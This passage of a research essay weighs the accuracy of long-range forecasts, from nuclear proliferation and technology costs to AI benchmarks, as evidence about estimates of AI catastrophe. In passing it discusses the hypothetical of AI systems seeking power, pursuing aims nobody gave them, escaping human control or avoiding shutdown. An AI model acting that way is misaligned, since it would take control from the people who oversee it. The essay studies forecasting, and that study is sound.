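| Iraq | 37% | 49% | No |
| Saudi Arabia | 6% | 14% | No |

Tetlock and colleagues found that nuclear experts exaggerated the danger less than generalists did. They had expected some exaggeration from the experts, since people often suspect specialists of overstating the danger they study to make their work seem more important. When experts gave a country more than a 50% chance, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for the generalists. This is some evidence against dismissing AI experts' higher estimates as professional bias, though it comes from a different profession.

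### What happened to accuracy over 25 years

Both the forecasts and the baseline had worse Brier scores over longer periods. More events happen in 25 years than in five, which moves the base rate closer to 50% and makes the questions harder. The useful comparison is therefore between each forecast and the baseline for the same period.

| Brier score | 5 years | 10 years | 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
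| Nuclear status, base rate | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Nuclear status, experts | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Nuclear status, others | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Borders, base rate | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.17 |
| Borders, experts | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders, others | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |

At 25 years, the nuclear experts still had about half the baseline's error, and the generalists had about four-fifths. In forecasts about borders, both groups improved on the baseline by about a third at ten years but only about an eighth at 25. Little can be learned from the five-year nuclear scores, because only one of those 42 forecasts came true.

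Another measure is how often a forecaster gave a higher probability to a country that changed than to one that didn't, regardless of the exact probabilities. Guessing would achieve this 50% of the time. For nuclear experts, the figure fell only from 98% at five years to 97% at 25, while for the generalists it fell from 93% to 89%. On borders it fell from 86% to 75%. At 25 years, border forecasters could still tell likely changes from unlikely ones, but their probabilities were only slightly more useful than the base rate.

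Tetlock and colleagues also fitted curves to these scores and extended them to 100 years. On these curves, border forecasters do no better than a coin toss shortly after 50 years, while nuclear experts still do much better than a coin toss after 100 years. Three periods are too few to support a projection that long.

The forecasters tended to raise their probabilities too little for later deadlines. If an event has a steady 10% chance of happening in any five-year period, it has a 19% chance of happening within ten years and a 41% chance within 25. Most people whose first probability was 10% or more gave later ones below what a steady risk implies. The nuclear experts' answers came closest to a steady risk. Forecasters of AI catastrophe may have good reasons to expect the risk to change over time, but a 2100 estimate barely higher than the 2050 one could also result from this mistake.

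### Easy questions and three countries

Skeptics can object that the nuclear questions were easy. Anyone who followed the news could have ruled out Sweden or Brazil, and the experts may have gained their lead by ruling out such countries more firmly. Tetlock and colleagues reply that the experts still lead when only the three countries that became nuclear powers count as hard cases. This is a weak test, because all three went nuclear, so whoever gave higher probabilities would score better. The experts also did better when Tetlock and colleagues added Iran, and then Iraq, Syria and Libya. That result is more convincing because the larger set includes countries that didn't go nuclear.

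Luck is harder to rule out. Tetlock and colleagues found less than a one in 1,000 chance of such a large gap between experts and generalists if neither group were better. But their test treated 126 scores, one for each candidate and period, as independent. All the successes came from India, Pakistan and North Korea, and Pakistan's 1998 tests followed India's, so the evidence is closer to two independent events, one in South Asia and one in North Korea, than to 126.

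According to the reply, if a government had acted whenever an expert's five-year forecast reached 30%, it would have caught 82% of the cases in which a country went nuclear, with false alarms in only 4% of the others. But Pakistan was the only country to go nuclear within five years of a forecast, so the 82% means that nine of 11 experts gave Pakistan at least a 30% chance.

Tetlock and colleagues also checked whether the experts' lead depended on how history happened to turn out. The lead grew slightly when they rescored the forecasts as if Iran had built a nuclear bomb, and it shrank but did not disappear when they added Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Libya.

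Three specialists in world politics wrote commentaries, which the reply summarizes. Treisman suggested that expertise helps most when causes are regular enough for specialists to learn but not so obvious that everyone knows them. A country needs certain materials, skills and motives to build a nuclear bomb, whereas borders change for many unrelated reasons. Solingen proposed that the generalists had assumed that threatened countries with the means to build a bomb would do so, and had overlooked sanctions and domestic politics. The forecasts fit this explanation fairly well. That assumption would have wrongly picked out eight countries, and the generalists gave six of them higher probabilities than the experts did.

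Poast's more basic criticism was that a government told of a 30% chance that Iran will acquire nuclear weapons mainly wants to know how sanctions or threats would change that probability. Tetlock and colleagues agree that a wide gap separates what forecasting researchers offer from what policymakers need.

### The forecasts of nuclear war

In 1997, the forecasters also estimated the probability that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat. This part of the study is the most like a forecast of AI catastrophe, because the event would be terrible and had not happened since 1945. The estimates also depended on the forecasters' beliefs about how the world works. Those who considered nuclear deterrence fragile gave higher probabilities at every deadline.

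| Average forecast of nuclear war | 10 years | 25 years | 50 years | 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts on nuclear proliferation | 5% | 11% | 29% | 40% |
| Others | 13% | 18% | 30% | 42% |

The experts' averages are close to what a constant risk would produce, since a 5% chance per decade compounds to 40% over a century. A constant 13% per decade would compound to 75%, so the generalists' 42% makes sense only if they expected the risk to fall steeply.

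No one used a nuclear weapon in the next 25 years, so the experts scored better, with an average log score of 0.09 against 0.21 (lower is better). If there had been a nuclear war before 2007, they would have scored worse, 3.21 against 2.63. Tetlock and colleagues call this a cautionary tale, because a single disaster can ruin the record of the best forecasters if they thought it less likely than other people did.

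The absence of nuclear war is also only weak evidence that the experts were right. On average, the experts gave 25 years without nuclear war an 89% chance and the generalists gave it 82%, so that outcome was about 1.09 times as likely under the experts' forecast as under the generalists'. A war would have been about 1.6 times as likely under the generalists' forecast.

The record is no help in choosing between the longer forecasts either, because the two groups nearly agree about what will happen by 50 years out. The two sides in the 2023 debate about AI risk also nearly agreed when asked about a much longer period. In both cases, the two sides disagree most about the period in which people have to decide what to do.

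### Why a hit rate is not calibration

Studies of old technology forecasts cover many more events than Tetlock's, but they are less informative because the forecasters seldom stated probabilities. In 1976 George Wise checked a large set of past forecasts in 18 areas. The share that proved right ranged from 18% for housing (four out of 22) to 78% in the most successful area, according to O'Reilly's *Learning from Past Forecasts and Assessments*. Many old forecasts are too ambiguous to judge, so figures like these describe only the clearer ones.

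A hit rate can't show whether forecasters were overconfident. Suppose two people each make 100 predictions and half of each person's predictions come true. Both have a hit rate of 50%, but if one was 90% sure of each prediction and the other was 50% sure, their Brier scores are 0.41 and 0.25. The first scores worse than a coin toss, while the second is perfectly calibrated. Open Philanthropy's review found that forecasters usually didn't say how sure they were, or used words such as "possibly" and "likely", which people interpret very differently.

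A high hit rate may also mean only that the forecasts were easy. For example, anyone can correctly predict that the world's population will be above five billion in ten years. Researchers could judge how hard a set of forecasts was by comparing it with a trend line or a poll of educated people taken at the time, but Open Philanthropy found that such comparisons were usually unavailable.

People can disagree even about what counts as a hit. A 1980 forecast had the world's population growing from 4.1 billion in 1975 to 6.35 billion in 2000, when it was actually about 6.1 billion. The forecast was within about 4% of the total but overestimated the growth by about an eighth, so a judge could count it as a hit or a miss. The records can also conflict. For a 1967 forecast of the number of Americans aged 14 and over in 2000, one of the two available sources counted only people aged 15 and over,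 and the two sources' figures differed substantially.

Forecasts about machine intelligence were among the vaguest. One, from 1964, was that automation would advance to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000. Open Philanthropy's reviewer asks whether this would include a machine that is good only at IQ tests, or one that beats people at chess. Those are very different achievements, so a judge could score the forecast as right or wrong depending on which one they counted.

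The review found a few studies that had systematically checked large collections of long-range forecasts, including Albright (2002) and Kott and Perconti (2018), and concluded that all of them had many of these weaknesses. Open Philanthropy then commissioned another study, which Mullins preregistered and completed in 2018. Mullins treated every forecast as a claim that something would first happen in about a certain year. This allows a forecast to be counted as approximately right, but it works badly for forecasts such as one from 1983 that large corporate farms with absentee owners would not account for a significant number of farms by 2000. Open Philanthropy advises against drawing major conclusions from the results.

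The forecasters also had little reason to be careful. As far as the reviewer could tell, neither the original researchers nor their funders ever checked the forecasts in even the most prominent long-range studies. So poor accuracy in these studies may partly reflect lack of effort, and would not show that good long-range forecasts are impossible.

### Cost trends with tested error bars

Forecasts of a technology's cost are much easier to score, because somebody records the cost year after year. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) used past costs to test both a forecasting method and its error bars. The method started from a general version of Moore's law, in which a technology's cost falls by a steady percentage each year.

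Their method takes the average yearly change over the past few years and extends it into the future. It uses the logarithm of the cost, which turns a steady percentage fall into a straight line. The actual cost also receives a random shock every year, and the shocks accumulate, so a bad year shifts the whole future path. If m is the number of past yearly changes used and τ is the number of years ahead, the expected squared error of the forecast grows in proportion to:

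τ + τ²/m

The first term comes from the accumulated shocks. The second comes from estimating the trend from a short record, since the effect of a small mistake in the yearly rate grows with every year of the forecast. With five past changes, the expression is 1.2 for one year ahead and 100 for 20 years ahead, so the typical error is about nine times as large at 20 years as at one.

To test this, Farmer and Lafond made 6,391 forecasts of up to 20 years for 53 technologies, including transistors, polyester fiber and Japanese beer. They based each forecast on the data available at some past date, then compared it with what happened. At first the average squared error was about twice what the formula predicted. After they allowed part of each year's shock to carry over into the next, the errors closely matched the predicted distribution, so outcomes fell outside the stated ranges about as often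 as they should have. At the longest horizons, progress tended to be slightly slower than forecast.

The test was a little easier than real forecasting. Farmer and Lafond chose how much of each shock carries over by fitting it to the same errors they used in the test. They also dropped 13 of their original 66 technologies because the full record showed no clear fall in cost. One of these was nuclear power, whose costs rose. A forecaster in the early years of nuclear power wouldn't have known to leave it out, and for several decades experts' forecasts of its costs in the United States were too low by a factor of about three.

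Realistic error bars on a long forecast can be very wide. Farmer and Lafond used 33 years of data to forecast the price of solar panels in 2030. The price in 2013 was $0.82 per watt. Their formula gives a middle estimate for 2030 of about $0.15 in 2013 dollars, with a 95% range from about $0.02 to $1.20. The top of the range is roughly 60 times the bottom, even though the price had fallen by about 10% a year since 1980. The forecast is still informative, because it gives only about a 5% chance that solar panels will cost more in 2030 than in 2013.

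Other researchers have compared Moore's law with Wright's law, which ties the fall in cost to the total amount produced instead of to time. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) tested six such laws on 62 technologies. Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. But *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that when one law is badly wrong, the other usually errs in the same direction and by a similar amount. Agreement between two models is weak support for a forecast if the same unexpected change would make both wrong.

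### Experts' ranges were too narrow

Meng, Way and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, compared ranges from experts and statistical models with the actual costs of six energy technologies in 2019. The forecasts were for at most ten years ahead. Each range ran from the 5th to the 95th percentile, so it should have contained the actual cost nine times out of ten. The models' ranges contained it much more often than the experts' did.

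The experts' ranges were too narrow, and the forecasts as a group also tended to be too high. The middle forecasts exceeded the actual costs for five of the six technologies, according to CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, a press release about the study. Meng and colleagues think the likely cause was a change across the energy industry, driven by government policies and market forces. A model that extends past trends can't account for such a change, and the experts, who could have considered it, did no better.

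Six related technologies over one decade are a small sample, and Meng and colleagues don't claim that models beat experts in general. Experts may be the only source of forecasts for a new technology, because a model needs past data. In Meng and colleagues' forecasts for 2030, experts again generally give narrower ranges than the models. These results are a good reason to suspect that an expert's range for AI risk is also too narrow, but they don't show how much wider it should be or whether the true risk is more likely to lie above or below it.

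### Where AI catastrophe fits

These records apply to different parts of an AI risk estimate. The first step in Carlsmith's six-step model is that advanced AI becomes possible and affordable to build. Cost trends can help estimate affordability, since people have recorded the price of computing power for decades. They can't show how much computing power advanced AI will need, or whether it will work.

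Forecasting whether companies will build such AI is a little like forecasting nuclear proliferation. In both cases, only a few organizations have the means, their preparations are partly visible, and specialists can study their motives. But by 1988 several countries had already built nuclear weapons and physicists knew exactly what a bomb required, whereas nobody has comparable knowledge of what it takes for an AI system to escape human control.

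The later steps, in which AI seeks power and humanity permanently loses it, are more like border changes, because they could happen in many different ways. Even with earlier wars and secessions to learn from, border forecasters had lost most of their advantage over the base rate after 25 years. The border experts were also no more accurate than the generalists. If AI catastrophe is similar, expertise alone is a poor reason to trust the AI experts' 3% over the superforecasters' 0.38%, but the border results are no reason to prefer the lower number either.

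## How accurate forecasts about AI have been

Forecasters' track record on AI comes mostly from questions about test scores and revenue up to a few years ahead. They have usually underestimated AI systems' test scores. How bad the overall record looks depends a good deal on which forecasts a reviewer chooses to check.

### The 2022 tournament's first 38 answers

The 2022 tournament that produced the 3% and 0.38% estimates of extinction also asked about nearer events. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had answers, on subjects including bioweapons, renewable energy and AI. The organizers scored them in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* and summarized the results in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

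Four questions were about how well AI would do on difficult tests. The table shows the probability each group had given to the results AI achieved.

| AI result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
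| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If these percentages are the chances that AI would do at least as well as it did, a well-calibrated forecaster's would average about 50%, not 100%. With four independent questions, such a forecaster would average 9.7% or less about once in 1,000 tries, and 24.6% or less about once in 25. But the questions weren't independent, because rapid improvement in language models contributed to all four results, so the table is closer to one large surprise than to four.

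Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines captured 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, while the superforecasters' median forecast was 0.32 million and the experts' was 0.60 million. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate.

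Both groups beat educated members of the public, whose typical score would have put them at about the 3rd percentile of the tournament's participants. But individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts cancelled out many individual errors and improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There is weak evidence that this median beat the no-change rule, and no evidence that it beat the trend rule.

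### Scores on AI questions alone

The simple rules had an advantage because many of the 38 questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or things that change slowly. On the four AI tests, the no-change rule would have predicted 2022's scores and no gold medal, so it would almost certainly have done worse than either group. The institute's summary compares the forecasters with the rules only on all the questions combined.

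A different survey allows a comparison on AI alone. Around the start of 2025, 421 people forecast where AI would stand at the end of that year, and Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports how they did. Some also gave a range they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer.

| Question | Starting value | Median forecast | Result | 80% ranges that contained the result |
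|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, AI research tasks (human experts score 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 86.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified, software problems | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 87.0% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70.0% |
| OSWorld, everyday computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 85.8% |
| FrontierMath, very hard math problems | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 76.5% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 57.7% |
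| Americans naming technology as the country's most important problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% | 73.0% |

The median forecast was closer than "no change" on six of the seven questions, all except public concern, which is a much clearer win than the tournament's. It is harder to tell whether the forecasters beat a trend line, because people who extended the RE-Bench trend got different answers depending on the data they used. On revenue, a trend line would also have been too low. The starting figure was out of date, and even tripling the true figure of about $6.4 billion, at the top of the growth rates many respondents assumed, gives only $19.2 billion.

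Strong forecasters also underestimated revenue growth. Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher who finished third of the 421, wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that her forecasts were somewhat too high for benchmarks and much too low for revenue.

The survey's questions closest to AI risk were about OpenAI's own ratings of how dangerous its models could be. The median respondent gave a 60% chance that the rating for cybersecurity would rise, 65% for the ability to act autonomously, and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear threats. All three rose. The Brier score of the median forecasts (lower is better) was 0.258, slightly worse than the 0.25 for always saying 50%. Three questions are far too few to show that these forecasters are no better than a coin toss. The largest miss was on chemical, biological and nuclear threats. Many respondents doubted that a model could soon give people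 with basic training real help in creating a biological or chemical threat, but Epoch AI judges that GPT-5.2 did so before the year ended.

Older results are less impressive. In 2019 Open Philanthropy paid for a set of AI questions on the forecasting site Metaculus, and 69 of the 111 had clear answers by June 2023. Prieto (2023) reports in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* that the site's combined forecasts narrowly beat chance, defined as spreading the probability evenly over all the allowed answers. About 70% of the forecasts did better than chance. Forecasters expected too little progress on benchmarks but too much growth in computing power and the number of research papers. They did about as well on questions roughly two years ahead as on those less than a year ahead.

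Metaculus rejected an earlier claim that its yes-or-no forecasts about AI were "near chance". It analyzed all 152 resolved AI questions and found that the forecasts clearly beat naive baselines, though they were less accurate than the site's forecasts on other subjects.

### How often the answer fell inside the range

Averaged over the seven questions in the 2025 survey, about 77% of the 80% ranges contained the result. That is close to the intended 80%, and far better than the experts' record on the cost of energy technologies. The ranges did much worse on revenue, where more than two-fifths missed. Fewer than half of the respondents gave a range, and those who did may have been more careful than the rest.

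When a Metaculus forecast was too optimistic, the result was more likely to fall below the forecast's 10th percentile than between its 10th and 50th. If the forecasts had been well calibrated, results would have fallen between the 10th and 50th percentiles four times as often as below the 10th. Prieto notes that the overly optimistic forecasts weren't near misses.

None of these ranges reached more than a few years ahead. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review from the research organization RAND, lists the shortage of forecasts with known outcomes as one of the field's main gaps. A forecaster whose one-year ranges are about right may still give ranges for 2050 that are much too narrow.

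### Todd's eighteen months

Errors on AI have been larger since then. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, checked forecasts against the previous 18 months and concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but were still too slow, while the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. These are some of the forecasts he used:

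| Forecast | Predicted | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Todd, FrontierMath score by the end of 2026 | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| Todd, score on LiveCodeBench Pro (programming problems) by the end of 2026 | 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Most forecasters, share of work tasks done with AI's help at the end of 2025 | 4% | 5.7% |
| Superforecasters, OpenAI and Anthropic's combined yearly revenue rate by the end of 2026 | $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
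| AI researchers, date when AI solves a major open math problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem | About 2054 | September 2026 |

Todd's forecasts for the two benchmarks were higher than most people's. Only the most optimistic quarter of superforecasters expected a score of 60% or more on the hard LiveCodeBench Pro problems even by 2030, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*.

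He gives two reasons for his mistakes. AI had begun to improve faster in 2024, and because he wasn't sure this would last, he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misjudged how benchmark scores grow. When a score is low, steady progress tends to multiply it, so if a score has risen from 2% to 4%, a later score of 10% is more likely to rise next to 20% than to 12%. Three of his five formal forecasts fell within his stated ranges, and the other two predicted much slower progress than occurred.

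Todd chose the forecasts himself, after the results were known. He started with his own and added answers from an expert panel, a survey of over 1,000 researchers, statements by company leaders, and *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress by the AI Futures Project. The timing of his check favors his conclusion, because by October 2026 AI could already have passed a forecast for the end of the year, proving it too slow, but hardly any such forecast could yet have proved too fast. For example, Todd's own forecast of $225 billion in AI revenue by the end of the year may turn out too high, but it could not yet be judged when he wrote.

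The forecasters' record also depends on which subjects they were asked about. Most of the misses involve benchmarks, mathematics or revenue, which all rose together. Todd says that he and most other forecasters were right to expect no large effect on GDP or employment by now. On a list with twenty questions about the wider economy, the same people would have looked much better, and the no-change rule better still. The choice of subjects doesn't account for an error as large as 32% against 94%, but it does mean that "almost everyone underestimated it" applies more to AI's abilities than to its effects.

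AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) uses a different selection of forecasts and gets nearly the opposite result. It collects what it considers the loudest public predictions. By September 2026 it had settled five, and only the prediction that AI would win gold at the Mathematical Olympiad had come true. The other four set dates that were too early, including predictions that AI would make radiologists obsolete and that it would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Predictions get attention partly because they are extreme, so a list like this will tend to include those with dates that are too early. The two checks also treat lateness differently. Todd found that what company leaders expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months, which he counts as a small error, while the ledger counts a prediction that comes true a year late as a miss.

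*AI 2027* predicted faster progress overall than has occurred, although its revenue forecast was too low. It put the largest AI company's annualized revenue for September 2026 at $38 billion, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) calculated that measurable progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as in their scenario. Later data raised this to about 75%. The original 65% would have been between 75% and 84% if they had weighted every prediction equally instead of every category of prediction.

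### Dates for advanced AI keep moving

Nobody can yet score forecasts of when AI will surpass people at almost everything, but many forecasters have revised theirs. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys by Grace and colleagues, AI researchers' median date for machines that outperform humans at every task moved from 2060 to 2047, and their median date for the full automation of labor moved from 2164 to 2116. The two dates were still 69 years apart in 2023, although AI that outperformed people at every task could presumably do every job. Sarma and colleagues add that a change of wording alone can shift such dates by ten to 15 years, about as much as the first date moved between the surveys.

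Changing a forecast isn't a mistake in itself, but a long run of revisions in one direction suggests that the forecaster is reacting too slowly. A forecaster who expects next year's evidence to support an earlier date should forecast an earlier date now.

The AI Futures Project moved its forecast dates earlier three times in 2026. In April, Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for AI that a company would value above all its human programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028 (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*). One reason was that the length of programming task AI could handle was doubling about every four months, rather than every five and a half, as he had previously estimated. Another reason was his judgment, after a new model impressed him, that such an AI would not need to be as capable as he had thought. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and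 Halstead, 2026) reported that the dates became slightly earlier again in August.

In November the evaluation group METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, though it would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. In response, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI able to replace the world's best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. In August, Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had given a 50% chance that it would arrive before 2029.

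Other forecasters expect a much slower course. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May. The survey defined AGI as AI that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals on nearly all tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree by 2100 that AGI exists, and a median date of 2050 if that happens. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median date of 2047.

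The experts gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2050, assuming it arrives this century. They put the chance of it arriving this century at 80%, so their answers imply only about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050. The chance reaches 50% in the late 2050s.

Superforecasters, who had expected the least from AI in 2022, now give a slightly earlier date than the experts. Over the nine months before the survey, their average rating of how important AI will be by 2040 also rose more, by 0.39 on a ten-point scale compared with 0.20 for the experts.

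An AI model nearly reached one of the panel's short-range forecasts before the survey closed. Participants predicted how long a software task AI would complete with 80% success by the end of 2026, measured by the time the task takes a human expert. The median expert said 3.4 hours, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. On May 8, with three days of the survey left, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for an Anthropic model.

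### Are accurate forecasters more worried?

The tournament's organizers wanted to know whether accuracy on short-range questions could show whose long-range forecasts to trust. So far it can't, because the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on the 38 questions and their estimates of any of the risks by 2100.

A real link could still exist. In a group of 169 people, luck alone often produces correlations of up to about 0.15 in either direction. A score based on 38 questions is a rough measure of skill, which makes any true correlation look weaker. If luck accounted for three-quarters of the differences in people's scores, a true correlation of 0.3 would show up as only 0.15. Many of the questions also had nothing to do with AI, so someone who foresaw the rise of language models could have lost that advantage by misjudging the price of hydrogen.

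The 2025 survey used only AI questions, and it shows no clear link between accuracy and expectations about advanced AI either. People who expected AI to surpass human workers at every task by 2030 scored about the same on the benchmarks as people who expected it later. The survey is a poor test of whether views on risk are linked to accuracy, because it had few skeptics. Three-quarters of its respondents gave more than a 10% chance that such AI would lead to an extremely bad outcome.

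### From capability to danger

Some readers will draw a conclusion from the direction of the errors instead of individual scores. The argument goes like this:

1. Superforecasters underestimated AI's progress more than experts did.
2. They did so because they expect the world to change slowly.
3. The same expectation is why they give low estimates of AI risk.
4. Their estimates of AI risk are therefore probably too low.

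The 2023 debate gives some support to the second and third steps, since the skeptics, most of them superforecasters, tended to assume slow change. But the same assumption made superforecasters' forecasts about hydrogen and carbon capture more accurate than the experts'.

The larger problem is that even accurate forecasts of AI's abilities don't establish what highly capable AI will do. A gold medal in mathematics shows that AI can solve hard problems when asked, but not whether it would pursue aims that nobody gave it or whether people could stop it. The two sides in the 2023 debate nearly agreed about AI's abilities by 2100, but disagreed about the risk.

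Carlsmith's six-step model shows how much a mistake about capability could matter. His estimate of catastrophe would rise from about 5% to 8% if the first step, the arrival of affordable advanced AI, were certain instead of 65% likely and the other steps stayed the same. Someone who had thought advanced AI very unlikely would have to raise their estimate by a larger factor. Yet even when both groups in the tournament assumed that AGI would arrive by 2070, the superforecasters' median estimate of the probability of extinction stayed well below the experts'.

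Faster progress could also make the later steps more likely, because it leaves less time for safety research and regulation. The median expert in the 2026 panel thought the risk by 2050 would be five times as high if progress up to 2030 is rapid as if it is slow. A forecaster who shares these views, and whom the past two years have persuaded to expect rapid progress, should be more worried than before. But the fivefold difference comes from the experts' opinions about how powerful AI will behave and how well people will respond, which the benchmark results don't test.

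Knowledge of AI's capabilities doesn't settle the matter either. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, found that many highly skilled machine-learning researchers knew little about the central ideas of AI safety, and that those least familiar with these ideas were the least concerned. Learning the arguments may make researchers worry, or researchers who already worry may be more likely to learn them.

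The same premise is missing from the opposite argument, that predictions of catastrophe are also exaggerated because bold predictions about radiologists and office workers failed. A forecast that AI will soon take over someone's job can be wrong because hospitals and companies are slow to change, which has little to do with whether a far more capable system would stay under control. The scored question closest to that issue, about OpenAI's rating for autonomy, covered whether a model would be able to do things such as avoid being shut down, but not whether it would try.

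## Testing catastrophe forecasts before they resolve

Catastrophe forecasts may take decades to resolve, so researchers have tried several ways to test them sooner. They pay forecasters to predict one another's answers, ask about nearer events that ought to change people's minds, look for contradictions between answers, and put the questions to AI systems with good records on short-range forecasts.

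### Paying forecasters to predict each other

In reciprocal scoring, organizers divide forecasters with good records into independent teams and pay each person for coming close to the other team's median. Nobody needs to know the outcome, so the method can score even forecasts of deaths a century from now. If everyone expects the others to try to forecast accurately, the best way to match them should be to do the same.

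In *Reciprocal Scoring* (2021), Karger, Monrad and colleagues tried this on questions that soon had answers. In early June 2021, 1,284 people recruited online forecast ten quantities for June 30, including Covid cases, oil prices and the weather. The researchers randomly assigned them to three groups, which were offered prizes for accuracy, prizes for matching a panel of superforecasters, or prizes drawn by lot. The table shows each group's median error, in standard deviations from the lottery group's average. Lower values mean more accurate forecasts.

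| Group | Error of the middle forecast | Error of the whole range |
|---|---|---|
| Prizes drawn by lot | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Prizes for accuracy | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Prizes for matching the panel | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| 17 superforecasters, prizes for accuracy | −0.87 | −0.82 |

On the main measure (first column), people paid for matching the panel did about as well as people paid for accuracy, and both groups did better than the lottery group. On the second measure, the matching group did worse than the accuracy group, and chance is a less likely explanation (p = 0.03). But that measure adds up the squared distances of five percentiles from the true value, which rewards narrow ranges, so the matching group may have scored worse only because it gave wider ranges.

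Forecasting three and a half weeks ahead is an easy test because everyone can look up the same recent figures. On a distant question, forecasters might agree on an answer without doing much work. Karger and colleagues imagine three people estimating how many deaths pandemics will cause over the next century. They could all say zero, all copy 100 million from a quick web search, or all say 500 million after serious modeling. If they are rewarded only for agreeing, they earn the same reward in each case. The proposed remedy is to include at least one person whom the others know to be diligent, so that they can match that person's answer only by doing the work.

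Careful work doesn't protect forecasters against an error they all share. In the mathematical model behind the method, each forecaster's evidence is off by a random amount, and these errors average out to zero. If everyone's evidence is off in the same direction, they can all be wrong and still collect their prizes. Suppose careful work would support a 3% risk of extinction, but forecasters all know that their colleagues consider 0.4% sensible. Anyone who worked out the 3% would lose money by reporting it.

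Karger and colleagues reply that people with strong records are unlikely to share a large bias, but those records come from short-range questions. They also worry that people will leave out facts the other team may not know. Large teams reduce this risk. If each of 50 opponents has a 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or 0.5%. Large teams don't help with an argument that everyone has read and most people reject.

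The researchers also had two teams of superforecasters predict one another's estimates of how 13 US policies would affect Covid deaths, and the teams largely agreed. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* says their ranking of the policies looked reasonable beside a leading study, but that even a perfect match would not have been very impressive, since forecasters could get one by finding that study and repeating it.

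The same post suggests a chain of prediction markets for distant questions. Traders today would bet on the price in a market five years from now, traders in that market would bet on the price in the next one, and only traders in the last market would bet on the event itself. Traders would get their money within five years, and the later ones would have better evidence. The chain fails for extinction because the final market can pay only those who bet on survival, which gives every earlier trader a reason to bet on a low price for extinction.

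Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock argue in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that reciprocal scoring would be worth using even if it improved only forecasts that look one to five years ahead. This modest claim offers little support for the tournament's estimates for 2100.

### Questions that should change people's minds

Another approach is to find an event that will or won't happen by about 2030 and that should change a person's estimate for 2100. A worked example from the Forecasting Research Institute has a skeptic who puts the risk of existential catastrophe at 1% and gives some warning sign a 20% chance of appearing. The skeptic's numbers imply a 67.4% chance of the sign if a catastrophe is coming and 19.5% if it isn't. Bayes's rule multiplies the odds of catastrophe, 0.01/0.99 or 0.0101, by the ratio of these chances:

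- If the sign appears: 0.0101 × 0.674/0.195 = 0.0349, a probability of 3.37%
- If it doesn't: 0.0101 × 0.326/0.805 = 0.0041, a probability of 0.41%

The skeptic's estimates under the two answers, weighted by the answers' 20% and 80% chances, must average 1%, because a skeptic who expected to raise their estimate on average should already have a higher one.

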